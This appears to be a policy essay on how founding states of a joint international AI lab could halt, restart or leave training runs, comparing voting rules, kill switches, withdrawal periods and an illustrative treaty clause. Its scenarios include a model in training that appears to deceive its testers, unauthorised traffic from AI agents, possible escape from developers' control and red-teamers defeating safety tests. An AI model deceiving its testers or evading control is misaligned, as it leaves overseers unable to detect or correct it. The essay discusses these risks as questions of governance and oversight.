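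In their commentary, Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus mainly as protection against pressure to relax the limits. They also mention the risk of overzealous officials imposing misguided restrictions, so they evidently want some obstacles to tightening the limits too.

But blocking a lower limit could weaken the agreement even if its text stayed the same. By their estimate, better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a developer within the limit of 10²⁴ operations could build a model that had previously needed nine times as many. The draft restricts research to slow such progress. If the restrictions fail, a country that vetoes a lower limit will in effect have allowed more capable AI.

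A related treaty draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead let a majority of the members present and voting decide if the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours (*Article III*). On a council of more than two, no single member could block an urgent tightening of the limits, but a majority could also loosen them against a member's will. The rule would make little difference on a council of two, because neither country could outvote the other.

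### Other voting and pause rules

The European lab proposed by Petropoulos and colleagues would have a board of government representatives. Votes could be weighted partly by each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority of unspecified size. The board would have to approve any significant scaling, so it could stop the lab from moving to much larger training runs. If scaling counted as a major decision, a minority of members could block it.

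The chapters on governance and membership contain no rule for pausing a training run in progress. The lab's management would have full autonomy over daily operations, so its executive director could probably order a pause. A member government that tried to force one might risk expulsion, because the board could expel members for serious breaches, including "deliberate obstruction" of the lab's mission. A government that repeatedly blocked training on safety grounds might see this as protecting the mission, while its partners called it obstruction. The paper cites Russia's veto at the United Nations as an example of the problem to avoid.

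The most explicit pause rules come from a design for a purely American project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a run immediately by contacting one designated person. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people:

1. Within an hour, the staff member might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams.
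2. If they found the threat credible, they would refer it to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
3. If nobody had resolved the problem by then, the board would decide whether to resume training or extend the pause.

The president could also order a halt. To resume training, the technical teams would have to give the board evidence that doing so was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board should need a supermajority to approve. For example, on a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, two members could keep a run paused. The board would also need a supermajority to let a model pass certain checkpoints, such as the start of training or its first use within the project.

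These rules make it much easier to stop training than to restart it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone could abuse them to sabotage the project, and offers an alternative in which staff can only request a pause. The risk would probably be greater in a joint lab, where a government might halt training to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute, as Hungary did when it blocked the Ukraine loan. Founders could copy the rule that a halt ends unless it soon gets wider support, but they would have to decide how many governments must agree to continue it.

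Governments could also build limits on AI into the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers who should approve changes to such limits. If a supermajority of states could change them, it might adopt a rule that slowed only one country's chips or models, so major states would each want enough votes to block a change alone. Some might still accept a supermajority rule as a safeguard against any one country becoming too powerful, provided they were unsure which country it would be used against.

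By the same reasoning, the United States would probably object to Forethought's plan for locking the weights, because it would hold only one of the nine shares and six other founders could unlock the weights without it. A right to veto unlocking would address that objection, but it would also let the United States keep a finished model from everyone else.

### Leaving the project and continuing without a member

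The table compares the proposals on stopping, restarting, leaving and continuing.

| Proposal | Who can stop a run | Who can restart it | Who can leave | May the rest continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's AGI project | The United States by vote, and perhaps any founder by kill switch | The United States by vote, with no rule for restarting after a kill switch | No rule | No rule |
| European lab | The board can refuse to scale up, but has no explicit power to pause | No rule | Perhaps any member, after an initial funding commitment | No rule |
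| American project | Any technical staff member, or the president | The board | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | The technical body | The technical body | Any party, after giving notice | Only within the agreement's limits |

Only the draft superintelligence agreement has a full procedure for leaving. A country that withdraws must first hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, so it cannot leave in order to train more powerful models. The remaining countries stay bound by the limits. For the European lab, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest only that its funding could follow that of CERN, the physics laboratory, whose members commit to paying for several years before they can withdraw.

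Neither of the two joint-lab proposals specifies what the other members may do after one calls a halt. Forethought's kill switches come closest to giving each founder a halt right, but the proposal has no clause allowing the others to continue and no rule against it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, rather than a shared lab. The post supports joint development if it comes with a credible plan to pause, but expresses doubt that anyone is offering one.

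## What a halt achieves if the other members can continue

Suppose New Zealand helps found a joint AI lab and later sees evidence that the model in training has learned to deceive its testers. New Zealand calls a halt, but the other eight founders think the evidence is weak and want to continue. Neither of the published joint-lab designs has a rule for this. The halt's effect depends on what the halt right covers and on whether the others need anything New Zealand controls.

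### Three powers called a halt right

A halt right in a treaty could let a member stop the shared project, stop every member's large training runs wherever they take place, or only withdraw its own money, staff and computers. These versions differ in what the other members can continue doing.

| Power | What stops if everyone obeys | What continues even then | What continues if the others carry on |
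|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the shared project | Training in the project's data centres | Members' own programmes and rivals outside | The project, under the other members |
| Stop every member's training | All large runs by members | Rivals outside, small runs and models already in use | All training except the halting member's |
| Withdraw support | The halting member's contribution | The project, with fewer resources | The same |

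The kill switches in Forethought's plan would stop only the shared project. But the draft treaty also forbids members from training models elsewhere with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. Together, the switches and the ban would come close to stopping everyone. However, this approval is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably use its majority to approve its own training run while the shared project was halted.

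Other proposals would let one country stop the rest directly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes schemes in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so any of them could halt development by withholding its key.

An unconditional right to continue would make the two stronger halt powers no more effective than the weakest. New Zealand could order the project or every member to stop, but only New Zealand would have to stop.

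### From halt to exit

The argument that such a halt is really an exit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A member calls a halt to avoid a danger.
2. The danger comes from the system being built, whoever builds it.
3. If the other members build it anyway, the halting member still faces the danger and has lost its vote on how they proceed.
4. A free right to continue therefore turns a halt into an exit.

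AI developers reasoned similarly about their own companies in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a pause by one company would change which company leads but accomplish much less than a joint pause.

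Companies have a commercial interest in this view, since it gives each of them an excuse not to slow down first. But many of the signatories are probably sincere, because they also asked the American government to support tools that could slow their own employers.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow itself but not the others. A company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action while this can still change the outcome. By that definition, New Zealand would control its own participation but not the danger it had detected.

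The paper also lists questions that every organisation building or using advanced AI should answer in public, including whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors continued. In a joint lab where the other members may freely continue, the competitors would be the halting member's own partners.

### Why a member might call a halt

Governments can halt a project for reasons other than danger, as Hungary did with the Ukraine loan. A government might also refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, in which case leaving the project would give it much of what it wanted.

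Perhaps more often, a member would want time to find out whether there is a danger at all. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A halt in May could have given them time to investigate. But if New Zealand had to leave the lab to halt, it would probably lose access to the model it wanted to examine, leaving it less able to investigate than if it had stayed.

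### Whether the danger reaches everyone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control over superintelligent AI as a public cost, because it threatens the developer and its rivals alike. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise describes the risks from powerful AI as affecting everyone, regardless of who develops it. Both papers assume this without testing it, but the assumption is reasonable for the harm they describe, because national borders would do little to contain an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

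Other harms stay where people use the system. An unreliable diagnostic model injures patients only in countries whose hospitals adopt it, and a government can ban it at home even if its neighbours don't. Against such harms, an exit protects the halting member about as well as a halt would.

The danger can also depend on who builds the system. If New Zealand had been the member insisting on thorough tests, its departure could make the model more dangerous. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

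*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model of a leading country and a follower that keeps racing. Two domestic rules lowered the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe: a monthly limit on risk, and a requirement to use only older models for AI research. Both raised the chance of a catastrophe worldwide, because they slowed the leader late in the race, when a follower with highly capable AI could catch up. The model's numbers are illustrative, but they show that a country can develop AI more safely and still be no safer from a catastrophe.

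If the feared harm is that one country uses AI to dominate the others, leaving would make matters worse, because the halting member would give up its say over a system that the remaining members might use against its interests.

### Why the EU objectors risked less

The EU had no common divorce rules when Sweden vetoed the proposal for them, and it would still have had none if the veto had held. Other states went ahead anyway, but the rules mostly affected the states that took part, so Sweden lost little by staying out.

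When a member calls a halt, the project already has chips, code and a partly trained model. If the other members may continue with these, the halt doesn't preserve the situation the objector wanted to protect. And if the danger is loss of control, the objector is exposed to it too.

The financial transaction tax is the closest EU parallel because it would have affected countries outside the group. But a court could have annulled the tax and governments could have refunded the money, while a loss of control over AI could not be reversed by any court. The right to join later, which protected Italy and Greece, would be of little use after a catastrophe.

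A member that calls a halt is less certain to lose its vote than to be exposed to the danger, since a treaty could let it keep its seat. For a small founder in Forethought's plan, the seat might carry little influence anyway.

### When a lone halt still helps

A halt can reduce the danger even if nobody follows it, most obviously by slowing the others. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, American AI is about four to eight months ahead of Chinese AI, but China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models, and a halt would cut off new supplies of both.

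Gan's model also gives the follower 12 months, but that figure comes from the AI Futures Project, so it is not separate evidence. Gan adds that a follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

Unlike either of these followers, the other members of a joint lab would have nothing to catch up on, because they would already have the lab's methods and perhaps its model weights. New Zealand could delay them only by taking away something they needed.

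Suppose a training run takes 100 days on all the lab's chips, and its speed is proportional to the number of chips it uses. If New Zealand controlled 6.25% of the chips and removed them, the run would take about 107 days. If the United States controlled half the chips and removed them, it would take 200.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that even an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. A one-week delay would allow little such work, and the members who had just dismissed the warning might not use the time for it.

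Some smaller members have more leverage over supplies than over the chips already installed. Forethought suggests that countries essential to chipmaking could bring the United States into a joint project by threatening to withhold processors or the lithography machines that chip factories need, or to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. They could also carry out these threats after a halt. A Dutch ban on exporting lithography machines could slow the expansion of chip production and so make later, larger models harder to train, but it would not interrupt the current training run.

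A halt is also a public warning. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed (CNA, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, 2026). OpenAI also matched Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, the only one of Amodei's three proposed steps that a company can take alone. But Amodei explicitly did not ask anyone to stop training, so these responses are weak evidence of how partners would react to a real halt.

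In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in AI training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A halt by a founding member should carry more weight than a letter, because the government calling it has seen the project from inside and is giving something up.

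Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such promises make others more likely to follow a halt, but only if one developer stops first or all stop together. If every developer waits for proof that the rest have stopped, none will stop. American competition law also makes it harder for companies to stop together. Felstead explains that a pause by one company raises little legal concern, while an agreement among competitors to pause could be illegal even if its purpose is safety.

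### How likely the others must be to follow

The decision to call a halt can be written as a comparison of what a member gains if its partners stop too and what it loses if they don't. Let *q* be the probability that they stop, *r* the risk of catastrophe that a joint stop avoids, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *S* the value of the member's seat. Assume that the member loses its seat if the others continue. On average, halting pays if

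*q* × *r* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *S*.

For example, let *L* be 1,000, *r* 0.02 and *S* 10. The member gains 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 if the others stop and loses 10 if they continue. Halting has a positive expected value if 20*q* is greater than 10(1 − *q*), so *q* must exceed one third. In general, *q* must exceed *S*/(*rL* + *S*).

If the others had no right to continue and obeyed the treaty, *q* would be 1, and any halt that reduced the risk would be worthwhile. A free right to continue makes a halt less worthwhile by lowering *q*.

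The formula omits several effects that can change the answer. The table first changes the values in the example, then adds some of these effects.

| Case | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 33% |
| The seat is worth 40 instead of 10 | 67% |
| A joint stop avoids a risk of only 0.1% | 91% |
| A halt that the others ignore still cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points | 20% |
| The member's exit raises the risk by 0.5 percentage points | 43% |
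| A joint stop delays benefits worth 5 to the member | 40% |

A member with weak early evidence, as in the 91% case, would need to be almost sure that its partners would halt too. A free right to continue would therefore discourage early warnings most. A lone halt would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than one percentage point. If the delayed benefits were worth 20 or more, a halt would never be worthwhile in this example.

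The formula also leaves out rivals outside the lab, who might build the same system, in which case a joint stop would avoid less risk. It leaves out later decisions too, although a member that gives up its seat today can't call a better-justified halt next year. And *q* is the same whoever calls the halt, though partners would probably take more notice of a member whose chips they needed.

Roussel and colleagues work out similar conditions for two rival countries, assuming that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They calculate how harmful a loss of control must be for a country to prefer pausing alongside its rival, and how harmful it must be for the country to pause even if the rival keeps racing. When only a joint pause is worthwhile, the outcome depends on whether the countries trust each other.

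*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the other side's response as a choice of its own. Two companies each decide how fast to develop AI. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both companies race. If the risk is high enough, the leader gains by slowing down briefly, even if its rival never slows down.

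At intermediate levels of risk, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and a company cannot move from racing to mutual restraint just by slowing down. In one example, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it makes racing the better choice.

So the same danger can occur with a high *q* or a low one, depending on what each side expects of the other. The two companies in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted the harm to society. Governments should count at least the harm to their own citizens, so the members of a joint lab may find restraint easier to sustain than competing companies would.

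### The case against an absolute halt right

If an unrestricted right to continue makes a halt so weak, the founders could forbid the other members to continue. Any member's halt would then bind all the others until that member lifted it. This would solve New Zealand's problem but create several new ones.

An absolute right to halt the lab would encourage members to use it to extract concessions. The European lab that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would cost about €30 million a day. A halt that left the whole lab idle for a month would therefore cost the members roughly €900 million, and they would have reason to offer large concessions to end it. Hungary used its vote on the Ukraine loan in this way. Finke points out a related danger in agreements to limit AI. If the limits can end only once a particular state has joined a global AI project, that state gains considerable influence over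 how long they last.

Honest mistakes would also become more frequent as more members held the right. If each of nine founders had a 5% chance of calling an unjustified halt in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 37%. With 27 members it would be 75%. Each mistaken halt would delay AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, even a short delay could mean many more deaths.

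Some states might refuse to join on these terms. The United States would supply most of the money in Forethought's plan and could build advanced AI without the others, so it has little reason to let any one of eight smaller partners stop it indefinitely. If it stayed out, those partners would have no seat, kill switches or halt right. Finke adds that governments will want a plausible way out of any agreement because their views of AI may change quickly, and that they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. The paper recommends allowing withdrawal at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a country outside the agreement catches up.

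A long halt could also hand the lead to such a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again before China overtook it. That answer works if the leader can end the pause when it chooses, but under an absolute halt right, only the member that called the halt could decide to resume.

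Even a halt that the leading rival joined might not last. In Gan's model, both countries keep acquiring computing power during a pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement would progress faster the later it did so. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, but 5.7 months if it started after two years. With the paper's illustrative values, the countries can sustain a voluntary pause for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

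Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed up, just as many treaties take effect only after enough states ratify them. A laboratory that signed early would then not have to stop alone. But the rule would not bind laboratories that never signed, and they acknowledge that even a signatory could withdraw, restructure or move its work abroad when a stop threatened years of effort.

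## Clauses for continuing after a member calls a halt

A halt achieves little if the other members may always continue, but if they may never continue, one member can stop the lab for as long as it likes. Founders could settle on something in between with a continuation clause, a rule on when and how the others may carry on. The clause has to guard against a member halting the project to win concessions on another matter, and against a majority dismissing a sound warning.

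Neither published plan for a joint lab contains such a clause, so the assessments in the table are inferences, mostly from the EU cases.

| Clause | Against a hostage-taker | Against a dismissive majority | EU case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum halt | Good, if one member cannot extend it | Weak, because the majority can wait | The patent, where nobody had fixed how long talks must last |
| Vote that includes the halting member | Good, unless it must be unanimous | Depends on finding allies | The Public Prosecutor's Office, which needed no vote from the others |
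| Finding by independent experts | Good, if the danger is testable | Good, if uncertainty favours the halt | The transaction tax, where a legal opinion carried weight |
| Bar on using shared assets | Poor | Good | The Ukraine loan, which relied on a shared budget |
| Promise not to train elsewhere | Poor on its own | Good | The transaction tax, which banks could have avoided from London |
| Research but no deployment | Fairly good | Poor if the danger arises in training | The Ukraine loan, which was law before it could be paid out |
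| Information and return | Little effect | Helps the member to warn again | The divorce rules, which Greece left and later rejoined |

### A fixed delay and a vote

Under a minimum halt, training would stay stopped for a set number of days before the others could restart it. The EU treaties set only a "reasonable period" for reaching agreement, and in the patent case the Court largely let the Council judge whether governments had tried hard enough. A lab's majority would have an interest in deciding it had waited long enough, so a fixed number of days would be safer. That number also has to be a minimum, unlike the four months in Article 86, which are only a deadline for the leaders' talks.

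Choosing the number is harder. Forethought thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable while AI is improving very quickly. OpenAI took about two months to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic in 2026. But waiting is expensive, and other industries shorten deliberation for that reason. The Danish Energy Agency's model agreement for companies that share an oil or gas licence normally gives their joint committee a month to consider a proposal that some of them want to pursue without the others. The committee has 48 hours if the proposal is to deepen or test a well that a rig is already drilling.

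A fixed end to the halt limits what a member can demand in exchange for lifting it, because the others can wait for it to expire. But they can also do this when the halt is based on a sound warning that they don't want to believe.

A vote at the end of the delay gives the member that raised the warning a chance to find allies. Founders would have to decide whether the members that called the halt may vote. Suppose restarting needs the support of two thirds of the founders entitled to vote, and everyone who did not call the halt wants to continue.

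| Founders calling the halt | If they may vote | If they may not |
|---|---|---|
| One of nine | 8 votes in favour, 6 needed: restarts | 8 in favour, 6 needed: restarts |
| Four of nine | 5 in favour, 6 needed: stays halted | 5 in favour, 4 needed: restarts |

Having a vote doesn't help a lone objector, but four objectors can use their votes to block a restart. If they lost those votes, as non-participating states do when a group of EU states adopts its rules, four of the other five members would be enough to restart the run.

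Each founder would also need an equal vote. If votes followed equity, as in Forethought's plan, a simple majority rule would let the United States end any halt alone, and under a two-thirds rule no halt could be ended without its support. But the United States may not want to pay for most of a lab in which it has one vote out of nine.

### Who decides whether the danger has passed

Founders could leave this question to independent experts and let training resume once the experts find that the project has dealt with the stated danger. Their review could expose a halt that a government had called to win a trade dispute, and it could make a sound warning hard for the majority to dismiss. The Council's lawyers had some of this influence over the financial transaction tax, although their opinion was not binding.

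The experts may find no proof that a run is safe or dangerous, for example if New Zealand stops it because the model seems to have learned to deceive its testers. If the rule requires proof of safety, the run would stay stopped, and a member using the halt to extract concessions would only have to allege a danger that nobody could disprove. Requiring proof of danger instead would let the run resume, so halts based on early warnings would rarely last.

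Finke considers expert councils as a way to decide when governments should relax a worldwide limit on AI, and expects governments to disagree with them. A council might give more weight to rogue AI and less to mass unemployment than a particular government does, or be more cautious than all the governments together. Governments might therefore see its power as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to sign. Asking the experts a narrower question would reduce this problem, and a halt makes that possible because the treaty can require the member calling it to name a specific danger.

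Even a narrow test can make a system seem safer than it is. Finke describes work by Zou and colleagues, whose testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition a treaty sets, whether or not that serves the condition's purpose. The experts would therefore need access to the model and freedom to choose their own tests, since the project could prepare for a published checklist.

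### Continuing with shared assets

A treaty could let the other members continue but bar them from using the shared model weights, computers or money. This would make a justified halt hard to bypass, because the others would have to rebuild much of the project. But it would also give leverage to a member that called a halt just to win concessions. If the eight smaller founders in Forethought's plan divided their 15% of the equity equally, New Zealand would own less than 2% of the lab but could stop the others from using any of it. Hungary had similar power over the Ukraine loan through the shared budget.

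Space and oil projects usually let members that want to proceed use common assets on agreed terms. The *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, distinguishes mandatory activities from optional programmes, such as developing a satellite or a launcher. A member state can stay out of an optional programme by declaring within three months that it is not interested. It then has no vote on matters concerning only that programme.

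Participants divide each programme into phases. A new phase starts only if two thirds of the participating states, together providing two thirds of the programme's funding, vote for it. If the vote fails, the states that still want to continue agree on arrangements among themselves and report to the agency's Council. A state that drops out at this point keeps the rights it has acquired but gains none from later work. It must still pay its share of spending already approved for the current phase. The agency owns the satellites and equipment on behalf of the participants, and only the Council can decide to transfer them.

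An AI lab could copy the phases by requiring a vote before each large training run, when stopping costs least. But this would not help a member that discovered a danger halfway through. Under the space convention, a single state has no right to stop work in progress. Two thirds of the participants can end a programme early if they provide two thirds of the funding, and a state can leave if costs rise more than 20% above the agreed budget.

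In oil and gas, the equivalent is a "sole-risk" clause in the agreement between companies that share a licence. If their joint committee declines to drill a well, the companies that want it can drill at their own cost and risk. Under the Danish Energy Agency's model agreement, they can use jointly owned data and equipment. The committee can object to their use of the equipment only on reasonable grounds, and any charge must be fair. The work must not conflict with a programme that the committee has approved or is actively considering, and it must start within 12 months or the companies lose the right to do it.

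A company that declined can often buy its way back in if the others find oil. Under the Danish agreement, it pays its original share of the cost, plus interest and a penalty that the companies negotiate. It has 28 days to decide whether to join further exploratory drilling and 90 days for the development of the field. Norway's standard terms set the price of rejoining after a successful exploration project at 1,000% of the company's share of the cost. A company with a 10% share in a $100 million well would therefore pay $10 million to join at the start, or $100 million to rejoin afterwards.

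Canadian companies that drill usually collect the premium by keeping the well's output until it has repaid a multiple of the drilling cost, typically 300% for a well in a known field and 500% for an exploratory one. Some Norwegian licences are stricter. If only some of the companies want to drill an exploration well, the others must leave the licence.

These premiums reward companies for risking money on a well that might have been dry, while the others avoided that risk. A member that calls a halt to AI training may not avoid the risk, because it could still suffer if the lab loses control of the model. Charging it a premium to rejoin would penalize it for having given a warning. That might deter some members from calling halts to gain leverage, but it would also deter honest warnings, especially from small members.

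Oil contracts also treat shared dangers differently from ordinary losses. The Danish agreement requires the companies that go ahead to compensate the others for damage, but not for underground damage, including damage to the reservoir. A widely used Canadian form contract forbids some of the companies from working on an existing well without the others if this would endanger health, safety or the environment. An AI lab would be better off following the Canadian rule, since no compensation could make up for a loss of control.

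### Information and return

A member that called a halt would want to stay informed and be able to come back. Greece was able to rejoin the enhanced cooperation on divorce law, though on terms that others had set. With a right to rejoin an AI lab, a member would lose less by calling a halt, whether its reason was good or bad.

A right to follow the run would probably be more useful to an outvoted member than a right to rejoin, because the member might find better evidence and call another halt while there was still time. EU states outside an enhanced cooperation keep a similar right to follow the Council's discussions.

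Oil companies share less. Under the Danish agreement, companies that drill alone normally keep the results to themselves. If someone proposes further drilling or development, the other companies can inspect the relevant data at the drillers' premises, but only to decide whether to take part. An AI lab might adopt a similar arrangement for security reasons, letting the halting member's experts study test results and training records at the lab without taking away the model weights.

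### Research without deployment

Founders might let the other members continue research during a halt but not deploy the model. The Commission was under a similar restriction for two months, when it could prepare the Ukraine loan payments but not make them. A halt that affected only deployment would be less disruptive than one that stopped the whole project, so it would be less useful for extracting concessions.

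But some dangers arise before deployment. The model might escape its developers' control during training, or someone might steal the weights. Researchers might also use the model to help build a more capable successor, which the project could classify as research rather than deployment. Because of this last danger, Forethought's draft treaty requires members that train very large models outside the project to accept oversight to verify that the models cannot meaningfully automate AI research. A continuation clause would have to count using a model for such research inside the lab as deployment.

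A ban on further training would be clearer, because researchers could still run the halted model to investigate the warning. It might also be easier to verify, because the chip monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose would first determine whether chips are training new models or running existing ones.

### Training elsewhere

A halt in the shared data centres would achieve little if the other members restarted the run in their own. To prevent this, every member could promise not to train comparable models elsewhere. The Commission similarly wanted to stop activity from moving elsewhere when it extended the financial transaction tax to London banks, which led the United Kingdom to sue. Members of a lab could avoid such a dispute by agreeing to the restriction in advance, though it would not bind countries that had never joined.

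The promise would make every halt more powerful, including one called in bad faith, so it would need to come with a way to end halts. Members would also have to check that the others were keeping the promise. Scher and colleagues would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that many of the ideal technical verification methods are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place.

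### Leaving at four months' notice

A member that can leave the treaty can also escape a promise not to train elsewhere. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. This figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories could lose their lead if they were still bound by the limit when that data centre opened.

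The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre was 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a leading AI data centre took only about four months. Finke based the notice period on the shorter time. This notice period is shorter than about 70% of those in a sample of 86 international agreements, and it would need to be even shorter if construction became faster. Finke also assumes that the signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's expansion. If no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing the most advanced AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

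In a joint lab, a right to withdraw could serve as a continuation clause. If New Zealand stopped a run, the other eight founders could all give notice and start training together four months later. New Zealand could then halt them for no longer than the notice period, unless the treaty barred them from using the shared weights and chips.

Limiting withdrawal to extraordinary events would prevent this only if someone other than the departing countries decided which events qualified. In nuclear treaties, governments have tended to decide this for themselves. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise that withdrawal. But a notice period can give a government time to reconsider,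 as North Korea did after an earlier announcement in 1993.

### Keys to one another's infrastructure

Finke assumes that no signatory can physically stop another, so a government would comply mainly to protect its reputation. That would change if states held keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues, who propose a 12-month withdrawal period, also raise the possibility of mutual kill switches or placing AI infrastructure in third countries.

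With such controls, the effect of a halt depends on how many keys the project needs. If it needs all of them, every holder has an absolute halt right, and a lost key could stop the lab by accident. If it needs only some, as under Forethought's two-thirds rule for unlocking model weights, a country that withholds its key can halt the project only if enough others withhold theirs too.

Voting to restart under the treaty should require the same number of countries as unlocking the weights with their keys. If five of nine founders could vote to restart but unlocking the weights took six, the other four could prevent a restart that the treaty allowed. Hungary's budget veto had the same effect on the Ukraine loan.

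### An illustrative clause

The following clause is only an illustration, written for a lab with nine founders. It combines a minimum halt, an expert finding, a vote, a ban on training elsewhere and a right to information.

1. Any founder may halt a training run by notifying the others of a danger and its evidence. The project shall stop the run within one day.
2. The halt shall last at least 30 days. Until it ends, no member shall train a comparable model elsewhere.
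3. A panel of independent experts, appointed in advance, shall have full access to the model. Within 25 days it shall report whether the project has dealt with the danger.
4. After 30 days, six founders may vote to resume training if the panel finds that the project has dealt with the danger. Otherwise, resuming requires eight votes. Founders that called the halt may vote.
5. Founders that vote against resuming shall keep their seats and their access to test results. A founder may halt the same run again only if the panel confirms that it has new evidence.

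If every founder votes, the outcome depends on how many oppose resuming and what the panel finds.

| Founders opposed | Panel finds the danger dealt with | Panel does not |
|---|---|---|
| One | Resumes | Resumes |
| Two or three | Resumes | Stays halted |
| Four or more | Stays halted | Stays halted |

Suppose New Zealand calls a halt because the model appears to deceive its testers. If the panel is satisfied by day 25, any six founders can restart the run after day 30. If the panel is not satisfied, all eight other founders must agree to restart, so New Zealand needs only one ally to keep the run stopped. If New Zealand were really bargaining over trade, it could delay the project by a month but could not extend the halt alone. The requirement for new evidence would also prevent the nine founders from taking turns to stop the same run for a total of 270 days.

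The clause would still let eight founders override both New Zealand and the panel. The treaty could prevent this by forbidding a restart until the panel was satisfied. But a few experts could then stop the project indefinitely, and the United States in particular would be unlikely to accept that.

If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany call the halt together, the other five founders are one vote short of restarting the run, so it stays stopped until at least one of the four changes its mind. This protects a warning that several governments believe, but it also lets four governments hold up the project after the panel has cleared the model.

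The treaty could reduce that risk by letting five founders restart the run after a few more months. Forethought describes a precedent in Intelsat, where some decisions needed less support after 60 days. But if the weights were locked under the two-thirds rule, the five would also need a way to unlock them without the other four.
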